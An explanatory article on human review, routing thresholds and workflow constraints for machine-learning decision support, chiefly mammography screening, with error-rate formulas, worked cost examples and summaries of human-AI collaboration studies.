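# Human review and workflow limits as safety measures for machine-learning decision support

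## How a model's output becomes a decision and where harm enters

Decision support is software whose output informs or proposes a decision that a person or organisation then takes. Machine-learning systems of this kind advise people who screen mammograms, plan radiotherapy, set bail, investigate benefit claims and order stock. A wrong output causes harm when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. An organisation can therefore reduce harm by improving the model or by changing what happens between the output and the action. The second approach relies on workflow constraints, which are rules or built-in limits on how people review a model's output, pass it on or act on it. The best-known constraint is the human in the loop, where a person, the reviewer, must act before the output takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output.

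### One mammogram from image to diagnosis

In the German breast screening programme, radiographers take four X-ray images of each woman, two per breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the case suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference that includes both readers and a head radiologist. If the case still looks suspicious after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI, and some of these women then have a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 screening sites added a commercial model, Vara MG, to this routine.

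The model scores every examination, and two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. Examinations in the highly unsuspicious band carry the tag "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and the rest carry no tag. If the radiologist reads an examination in the highly suspicious band and judges it unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net appears and marks the suspect region. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert. The other radiologist sees these tags and alerts only if they have also chosen the viewer that displays the model's output.

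Things can go wrong before the model produces a score. Its input depends on the X-ray machine and the software that processes the picture, both of which vary. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models of machine, each with between two and seven versions of workstation software in use. After one software upgrade, the share of women whom a commercial model marked for recall rose threefold, although Mackenzie and colleagues say the upgrade's effect on the images was hardly visible to the human eye. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* gives that share as 47.7% before researchers reset the threshold and 13.0% afterwards. Radiologists would notice an increase that large, even if they didn't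 know the cause. They could mistake a drop in flags for a month with fewer suspicious scans.

A flaw can also lie in what the developers trained the model to predict. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recounts how a commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Health services spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm predicted spending accurately but passed over many Black patients who needed the care. A clinician who looks at one patient's score at a time cannot see this pattern.

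Monitoring is the constraint that acts on such faults. It means tracking flags, overrides and outcomes across many cases, both before and after launch. Before launch, a site can run the model in shadow mode, recording its output on live cases without showing it to anyone who makes decisions. Google's mammography model ran this way on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

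Even with sound data, the choice of threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold for suspicion raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The same threshold may also correspond to different levels of risk in different groups of people. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* compares women with and without earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a small metal marker left in the breast. Among examinations that the tool placed in its "elevated" risk category, radiologists found cancer in 136 per 1,000 for women with neither surgery nor a clip, and in about 49 per 1,000 for women with either.

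Routing is the constraint that uses a model's score to decide which cases software handles automatically and which get one or more human reviews. A site that knew about the surgery problem could send those women to ordinary double reading whatever their score. Routing can also change the number of readers for everyone. EDITH, a British trial that started inviting women in November 2026, compares ordinary double reading, a model in place of the second reader, and a model used for triage, according to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the national cancer director promises that a specialist will still see every scan.

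The output then has to reach a person, and the form it takes matters a great deal. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes Transpara, another commercial mammography system, which scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marks it on the image only if the score is above a threshold. The user sets the threshold, which is 60 by default. If the highest-scoring region falls just below it, the radiologist sees the same unmarked image as when the software finds nothing.

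When the reviewer sees the output also matters. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a concurrent workflow, where the output is available from the beginning, from a sequential one, where the clinician makes an initial review and then sees the output before deciding. The German software mixes the two, since the "normal" tag appears before the radiologist opens the case and the safety net comes after. In the study behind *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists saw no output during their first reading. The software sent cases with its top score to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists saw its results.

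In an independent first judgement, also called cognitive forcing, the workflow requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the model's output. Designers can enforce this with a hard stop, which blocks an action until a condition is met. A soft stop only shows a warning, which the reviewer can click past.

Authority to override and staffing also constrain the reviewer at the moment of judgement. In the German programme, either radiologist can send a case to the conference, both must clear it for the woman to get an all-clear without a conference, and neither can recall her alone. Those rules set the reviewer's authority, but how well the reviewer can use it depends on staffing, meaning how many people review, how skilled they are and how long they have for each case. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* warns that a required sign-off documents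 a checkpoint but does not by itself establish control, which also depends on whether the person had the information, time, competence and independence to disagree, and a practical way to stop the process.

Finally, the workflow limits the action a high score can trigger. The conference, further tests and biopsy all come before surgery, and each can expose a false alarm. There are no such checks after both radiologists accept a wrong "normal". The woman gets her all-clear, and nobody looks again until her next screening or until she has symptoms. The German design puts its alert at this weak point. In a related recommendation for software that carries out clinical tasks, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says human oversight is most useful before an irreversible or high-consequence action and least useful as a nominal check at the end.

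### Advice, confirmed action and delegated action

In the German case the software only advises. Newer systems can also prepare an order, send a message to a patient or start a series of steps, and the reviewer's role changes with each. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The level names below are theirs, and the screening examples are added as illustrations.

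| Level | Name | What it might look like in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software places a woman's earlier images beside the new ones |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software marks a region and suggests a second look |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares a recall order, which goes out once a radiologist approves it for that woman |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software clears examinations below a set score and no radiologist reads them |
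| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software sets each woman's next screening date and revises its plan as results arrive |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. Unlike A1 software, A2 software prepares actions that a computer system could execute, and a person must authorise each one before release. A3 software doesn't need approval for each case, because whoever sets it up decides in advance what it may do.

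Liu and Liu apply the scale to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same product can have different levels. Vara MG fits A1 as the German sites used it. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a hypothetical arrangement in which no one read examinations tagged "normal". The model and its scores would be the same, but this workflow decision alone would move Vara MG from A1 to A3.

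A2 and A3 are also harder to tell apart in a clinic than in theory. Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves forty prepared orders in a minute can hardly be making an informed decision about each one, so in practice that workflow runs at A3, even though the doctor approves every order.

The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. Other schemes also address how much a system may do before a person approves it, but they grade different things. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses levels L0 to L5, with systems moving from advice to delegated execution at L3. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify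 the output, and the need for a doctor's contextual judgement, and it reserves a bottom tier for work that nobody should delegate. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* calls for explicit limits that separate automatic actions from those a clinician must confirm and those that need escalation. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises the association's October 2026 framework, which says that a system's authority should change as evidence about its performance comes in.

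### The four results of review

When a person reviews an output, they may accept a right output, accept a wrong one, correct a wrong one or overturn a right one. Two rates summarise the reviewer's contribution. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The wrong-override rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers replace with a wrong decision.

Both rates are necessary because right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 25 of the wrong ones (50%) and overturn 30 of the 950 right ones (about 3%). The workflow then produces 55 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the model alone. Review may still be worth having if the errors it removes are worse than those it adds, for example if it prevents missed cancers but leads to unnecessary ultrasounds.

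Automation bias is a well-studied cause of accepting wrong outputs. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Sánchez notes that aviation researchers described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. In the mammography workflow, a radiologist shows the first form by talking themselves into seeing a lesion where the safety net has drawn a mark, and the second by skimming an examination because it is tagged "normal" and so overlooking a tumour. Sánchez argues that a missing alert may do as much harm as a wrong one, and it is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look again.

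The opposite failure is excessive distrust. A reviewer who dismisses every alert rejects the true ones along with the false. Warnings that a model is often wrong may keep reviewers from deferring to it too much but lead them to override correct outputs, and praise for its accuracy may do the reverse. A workflow needs selective reliance, which Sánchez calls calibrated: the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement.

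A service cannot easily tell which of the four results is occurring. An override log records how often reviewers disagree with the model, but not who was right. Women who are recalled soon have a test result, but a cancer missed in women whom everyone cleared comes to light months or years later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screening rounds. Services can measure the catch rate sooner by placing seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers, among real work. Measured rates vary widely with the reviewer's skill and time.

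### Bainbridge's argument and the spread of human review

Doubts about whether people can monitor machines well are much older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

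Bainbridge gave several reasons why this duty is so hard. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only been monitoring may be out of practice in an emergency, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator who has not been controlling the plant also needs time to work out its current state.

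Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge concluded. Bainbridge also doubted the usual remedies. Managers who made operators keep a log found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, an early example of approval given without real review. Deliberately making the computer fail more often, to keep operators alert, would make them trust it less. Operators objected to the role as well. At one plant, the night shift switched the process to manual control unless management was present. Bainbridge connected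 this with the importance of skill to workers, since a job of pure monitoring is very boring and carries great responsibility, but gives no chance to keep up the skills it demands.

The paper became a standard reference in research on people and machines, and Strauch judged its concerns still relevant decades later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on the original paper to argue that human factors, the study of how people work with technology, tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of the field's common solutions would work without that variability.

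Human review became the standard safeguard for decision support. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* describes the usual arrangement in health care, in which clinicians make all clinical decisions and the software only supports them. Sánchez lists mandatory human oversight among the most commonly proposed protections, and legislators have written versions of it into law. Human review is appealing because it leaves a named person responsible and an organisation can add it without changing the model.

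Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly to people who only monitor an automated system. The German radiologists still read every image themselves, which keeps them in practice and lets them compare their own judgment with the software's. They do face the vigilance problem, because they read hundreds of images each week and most show no sign of cancer. A site that stopped reading the examinations tagged "normal" would relieve some of the tedium but leave its radiologists with a higher proportion of difficult cases. Bainbridge also warned that the difficult parts of a job can become harder when automation takes away the easy parts.

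## Estimating whether a better model or a tighter workflow prevents more harm

A service that wants fewer wrong decisions can pay for a more accurate model or for better review of the model it already has. Three numbers give a first estimate of which will do more: the model's error rate m, the catch rate c and the wrong-override rate f. If people review every output, uncaught model errors make up a share m(1 − c) of all cases and wrong overrides a share (1 − m)f. Adding the two gives the final error rate:

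E = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper about paying people to check a model's work, assumes that a reviewer either corrects an error or accepts the output, and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. This simplifies the algebra, but it leaves out the term for errors that reviewers introduce, which often determines whether a better model or a tighter workflow prevents more harm.

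### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10,000 cases. Its model errs on 6% of them, and its reviewers catch 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 2% of right ones. The model makes 600 errors, and the reviewers correct 300. They also wrongly override 188 of the 9,400 right outputs, so the service makes 488 wrong decisions. In the last column of the table, each uncaught model error counts as ten units of harm and each wrong override as one.

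| Arrangement | m | c | f | Uncaught model errors | Wrong overrides | Total errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6% | 50% | 2% | 300 | 188 | 488 | 3,188 |
| Better model | 3% | 50% | 2% | 150 | 194 | 344 | 1,694 |
| Better model, catch rate falls | 3% | 30% | 2% | 210 | 194 | 404 | 2,294 |
| Better review | 6% | 75% | 2% | 150 | 188 | 338 | 1,688 |
| Better review, more wrong overrides | 6% | 75% | 4% | 150 | 376 | 526 | 1,876 |
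| Original model, no review | 6% | – | – | 600 | 0 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Better model, no review | 3% | – | – | 300 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |

Halving the model's error rate and raising the catch rate to 75% leave nearly the same number of errors, 344 and 338, so the choice depends on side effects. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a better model may lower the catch rate. If the catch rate falls to 30%, the better model leaves 404 errors. Reviewers who try to catch more errors may also reject more correct outputs. If f rises to 4%, the stricter review leaves 526 errors, more than the service had before.

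From the starting point, lowering m by one percentage point prevents 48 errors, raising c by one point prevents 6, and lowering f by one point prevents 94. A manager who tracks only the catch rate therefore overlooks f, which has a larger effect.

A simulation of American food-benefit payments also produced a near-tie. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), software flags likely payment errors with a detection rate of 80%, and staff correct them with a success rate of 80%. When staff also carry out ordinary reviews, 25 jurisdictions can still reach the target if the detection rate falls to 60%, and 24 can if the correction rate does. Raising either rate to 100% brings the number to 27. Much of this follows from the set-up, because this process removes an error only if the software flags it and staff then correct it, so the two rates multiply. Equal changes in the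 two rates may not cost the same.

E is also only a rate, so total harm depends on the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

### Severity and delay

To account for severity and delay, let a be the average harm from an uncaught model error, b the average harm from a wrong override, and d the average cost per case of waiting for the reviewer. The expected harm per case is then:

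H = a·m(1 − c) + b·(1 − m)f + d

The table's last column uses a = 10 and b = 1 and leaves out delay. With these weights, the stricter review that doubled wrong overrides looks like a clear improvement, with 1,876 units of harm instead of 3,188. A drop in the catch rate after a model upgrade now does more damage, raising harm from 1,694 to 2,294. A service can tolerate reviewers who override too readily if missed errors are its main concern, but not if the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

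The formula groups errors by who made them, but their severity depends on what goes wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a correct cancer flag causes a missed cancer, not a false alarm. If this happens often, analysts should estimate m, c and f separately for patients with and without the disease, then add the results.

Reviewers may also catch the worst errors more often than they catch errors on average. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in a language model's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts doubted 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If the same holds elsewhere, a single catch rate for all errors understates the harm that review prevents.

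Delay can cancel these gains. In the example, review at the starting point removes 2,812 units of harm over 10,000 cases, so it is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 0.28 units of harm per case. With a model that errs on 1% of cases, the limit is about 0.03 units. An hour's wait matters far more in an emergency department than for a stock order.

The estimate should also include the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares this with the time lost to missed errors in an experiment where one language model checks financial statements drafted by another. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, and each missed error loses 10 hours. Nine lookups find every planted error and take 27 minutes, so a full check saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The checking model found about a third of the planted errors with a single lookup. At that rate, one lookup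 saves time overall once about 1.6% of drafts contain an error, which suggests that a service with a good model should consider partial checks before it stops checking altogether.

### The break-even condition

Without review, the error rate is simply m. Review lowers it when m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f is less than m, which simplifies to:

mc > (1 − m)f

The left side is the share of cases in which reviewers correct an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. If reviewers catch half of the wrong outputs, f must stay below about 3.2% when the model errs on 6% of cases, about 1.5% when it errs on 3%, and about 0.5% when it errs on 1%.

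The table already contains a failure of this kind. After the service halves its model's error rate, it has 344 errors with review and would have 300 without. The reviewers are as good as before, but the model now makes too few errors for their corrections to outnumber the errors they introduce. At a model error rate of 1%, the same reviewers would raise the number of errors from 100 to 248.

Rearranging the condition gives m > f/(c + f), so a given group of reviewers is useful only if the model's error rate is above this threshold. For c = 50% and f = 2%, the threshold is about 3.8%. The experts in *EduPanel* doubted 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they doubted, correcting each planted error and replacing each correct rating with a wrong one, they would have reduced errors only for a model that was wrong more than about 18.5% of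 the time. But they seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the model's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Counting doubts as catches would therefore overstate the benefit of such a review.

Two theoretical papers reach related conclusions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that an assisted person can beat both the model alone and the person alone only over a certain range of model ability. Above that range, people misuse the model's advice often enough that using the model alone gives better results. The range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the model's, presumably because a reviewer who knows only what the model knows has little to add. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* finds that if an organisation pays reviewers only according to observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining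 their effort rises without limit as the model improves. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each correct decision gains from checking only when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 6%, the bonus has to be about six times as large to reward the same effort.

A service should not necessarily drop review as soon as its model passes the break-even point. With the ten-to-one weights, review still reduces harm at error rates of 3% and 1%, and at 1% it brings 1,000 units down to 698. A model's error rate can also change suddenly, as it may have done when a software upgrade tripled one mammography model's recall flags. If m jumped to 20%, the reviewers in the example would remove 1,000 errors and add 160. Part of the value of review is protection against such jumps, so an average taken over months when the model performs well underestimates it.

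### Experiments on people working with models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured a person alone, a model alone and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

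People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the model (g = 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model outperformed people (g = −0.54). Results were also worse for decisions between fixed options, the usual form of decision support, than for tasks such as writing.

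One set of experiments within the analysis shows why a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide. Participants detected fake hotel reviews and identified birds, using the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the model on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the model on the birds. The model's error rate, m, was 27% in both tasks, but the final error rate was 31% for the reviews and 10% for the birds. Participants added more errors than they removed on the reviews and removed far more than they added on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

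Later work qualifies the average without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any outcome feedback. The combination of human and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants received feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, a reviewer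 who has used a system for a year with regular feedback may do better than these participants.

The newest update covers generative models, which produce text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and extract results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people working with models did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate is based on only the 54 experiments that also tested the model alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and models handled different parts of the task, but those studies may differ in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments.

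A limit on how much reviewers could add may explain some of these losses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared human raters with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and found that the humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. A perfect method of choosing between them could therefore gain at most 8.9 percentage points over the model alone. The methods tested for combining their judgements gained 0.4 points.

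Overall accuracy can also rise while the catch rate falls. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the model's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose. The formula allows for this, because people who follow the model more closely also wrongly override fewer correct outputs. If a missed error is much worse than a wrong override, harm may rise along with accuracy. Something similar may have happened in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), where teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and they found fewer of the major errors.

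There is less medical evidence on language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their pooled result is compatible with anything from a large loss of accuracy to a very large gain. Clinicians using a model saved no time overall and did not always outperform the model alone.

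These experiments mostly give every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues cite radiology and bail as settings where people may be worth including because they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if a model is more accurate on average.

### Updates that upset the reviewer

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an early demonstration that a more accurate model can make a person and model perform worse together. It describes a doctor who has learned over a year that a system with 95% accuracy is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that has 98% accuracy but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust the system for those patients, although it is now least reliable for them.

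In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the true answer from a perfect tool, for no reward. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on every blue square. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares, workers earned more. If Marvin now failed on other objects, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had received no update.

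The same paper shows that ordinary retraining can greatly change which cases a model gets wrong. Training a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200 made it better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. Yet the new version was right on only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right. Bansal and colleagues found that penalizing new errors during training could often make an update more compatible with the old version, with little loss of accuracy.

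Those models are long out of date, but the problem can arise whenever a service replaces a model and its staff keep their old habits. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that testing an updated model's accuracy does not settle how well people will work with it. According to the analysis in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), whether a more capable model improves the joint result also depends on how workers misjudge its ability and adjust their effort.

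A model update that lowers reviewers' catch rate is most dangerous where they used to catch nearly every error. Suppose they caught 90% of the errors of a model that was wrong 20% of the time, so that 2% of cases ended in an uncaught error. If an update cuts the model's error rate to 15% but the catch rate drops to 70%, that share rises to 4.5%. Where reviewers already caught few errors, a drop in their catch rate can let fewer additional errors through.

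### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

The formula assumes that someone runs the model and reads its output. The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope whose software checks for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease. Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* reports that the device had 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity for heart failure in an earlier study of more than 1,000 NHS patients. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians decide when to use the device.

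Researchers randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to use AI-enabled stethoscopes (96 practices with 701,933 patients) or give usual care (109 practices with 851,242 patients), according to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. After 12 months, the stethoscope practices had not significantly increased diagnoses of any of the three conditions. For heart failure, the *Lancet* abstract, quoted in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), reports a diagnosis rate 0.94 times that of usual care (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely.

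Use of the device declined over the year. Nearly 40% of practices had stopped using it by month 12, according to Pillay's newsletter essay *The Algorithm Is Not Enough*. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports nearly 13,000 examinations in total, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients in the stethoscope group. One of the investigators told Medcalf that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with existing patient records.

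By contrast, patients whom doctors did examine with the device had 2.33 times the rate of heart failure diagnoses, 3.45 times the rate for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times the rate for valve disease, compared with matched patients in the control practices. News coverage in 2025 reported this comparison before the full paper appeared. StatsChat objects that the comparison loses the benefit of randomisation because doctors chose whom to examine, and that it covers only about half of the examined patients because the researchers could not link the records of the rest. Doctors may well have used the device on people they already suspected of having heart disease.

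The randomised result therefore has two possible explanations. Doctors may have used a helpful device too rarely for it to make a difference, or the device might have added little however often they used it. The low number of examinations makes the first explanation plausible, but the trial does not prove it. If staff use a model in only 2% of the cases where it could help, a more accurate version will improve only those cases.

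*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial of a model that searches patient records for signs of dementia, used alone or with a patient questionnaire. The model alone did not increase new diagnoses, which were made in 10.3% of patients compared with 12.4% under usual care. In clinics that added the questionnaire, the rate was 15.4%. The questionnaire may have produced much of that gain by itself, but adding it changed the workflow rather than the model.

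### The case for improving the model

A better model helps in every case where someone uses it, including those nobody reviews, and it takes no staff time. Reviewing 10,000 cases at three minutes each takes 500 hours, and the service has to find those hours again for the next 10,000. A developer can send one model improvement to every site.

Improving the model is also the safer choice in the worked example. If the service halves its model's error rate, the catch rate would have to fall from 50% to 2% to cancel the gain. The gain from raising the catch rate to 75% is lost if the wrong-override rate rises from 2% to 3.6%. Bansal and colleagues showed that a model update can make outcomes worse, but reviewers like these would have to become far less vigilant for that to happen.

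The experiments also support improving the model. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from a model that outperformed them (g = 0.74 over people alone) than from one that did not, although they still did worse than the model alone. In a randomised trial covered by the same review as the dementia trial, software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%. Better advice does affect patients' care, although some of the benefit may be lost before it reaches them.

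Developers can also improve a model's uncertainty estimates without changing how often it is right. A model has well-calibrated uncertainty if, among the outputs it rates as 90% likely to be right, about 90% are. Suppose the model in the example still makes 600 errors, but 480 of them are among the 2,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewers with the same skill who check only those cases correct 240 errors and add about 30. The service ends up with about 390 errors instead of 488, and the reviewers do a fifth of the work. If the confidence scores were uninformative, so that the reviewers in effect checked 2,000 random cases, about 578 errors would remain.

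Calibration also helps a service decide where to stop reviewing. The uncertain group has an error rate of 24%, far above the 3.8% at which these reviewers break even, and the remaining 8,000 cases have a rate of 1.5%, well below it. A service can separate the two groups this way only if the model's stated confidence matches its real error rate, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes that the match is poor in some domains. Reviewers would not see an error that the model made with high confidence.

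## Choosing which cases a person must review

Few services can have a person examine every output with equal care, and the break-even condition implies that some outputs are better left unreviewed. The simplest routing policy is to review everything, as the German screening sites do. A service can review a random sample, which corrects only the errors in that sample but also provides an estimate of how often the model is wrong. It can set two score thresholds, so that software clears the cases below the lower one and flags those above the upper one, while people review the cases in between. It can also give every case one reader and add a second for cases with high scores. Or people can decide every case first, and the model then rechecks the ones they cleared and sends back those with high scores.

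### The expected-cost rule

The best option for a case depends on how likely it is to be a true one, such as a mammogram that shows cancer, and on what each mistake costs. Let p be that probability, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a review. The reviewer misses a share u of true cases and falsely flags a share v of non-cases. The expected costs are:

- automatic clearing: M·p
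- automatic flagging: F·(1 − p)
- review: r + u·M·p + v·F·(1 − p)

The service should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer misses 15% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

| Risk (p) | Clear automatically | Review | Flag automatically | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 4.98 | Clear |
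| 2% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 4.90 | Review |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.23 | 4.50 | Review |
| 30% | 30.00 | 5.18 | 3.50 | Flag |

Setting the costs equal in pairs gives the two thresholds:

lower threshold = (r + vF) / ((1 − u)M + vF) = 0.75 / 85.25, or about 0.9%

upper threshold = ((1 − v)F − r) / ((1 − v)F + uM) = 4.25 / 19.75, or about 22%

At the upper threshold of 22% risk, letting the software flag cases leads to a smaller loss here than sending them to a reviewer, even though it raises between three and four false alarms for each true case. A false alarm counts as a loss of only 5, while a reviewer would dismiss 15% of the true cases, at a loss of 100 each. The answer would be different if flagging led straight to surgery instead of another scan.

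A service without enough staff to review the whole middle band should start with the cases where review reduces expected loss the most. In this example, those are the cases near 4.8% risk, where clearing and flagging without review have the same expected loss. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that with a fixed review budget, people should review the cases closest to 50% if both kinds of error are equally bad and reviewers are perfect. Many services likewise send people the cases the model is least sure about, but the cases near 50% are the wrong ones to send if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

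The rule also applies to second reviews. A case with a 20% risk before review still has a risk of about 3.8% after the reviewer in the example clears it. A second review of a cleared case is worthwhile if the risk was above about 5.3% before the first review. This supports giving risky cases a second reader and having a model recheck cases that people cleared. The 5.3% figure assumes that the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's. A second radiologist who overlooks the same faint lesions as the first adds much less.

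### Varying reviewer error and miscalibrated scores

The rule treats u and v as fixed, but reviewers find some cases harder than others. If cancers with low scores are also hard for people to see, and reviewers miss half of them, review achieves less and the lower threshold rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. The upper threshold is more sensitive to the miss rate. Review remains preferable to automatic flagging up to a risk of 44% if reviewers miss 5% of the true cases with high scores, but only up to 12% if they miss 30%. A service that measures only an average miss rate could therefore set its upper threshold badly wrong, so it should measure reviewers' errors separately for each range of scores.

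Miscalibrated scores do more damage at the low end, where nobody reviews the cases. If the model puts 10,000 cases at 0.5% risk, the service clears them all and expects 50 misses. If the true risk is 2%, there are 200 misses, which cost 20,000 units, while reviewing the cases would have cost about 10,450.

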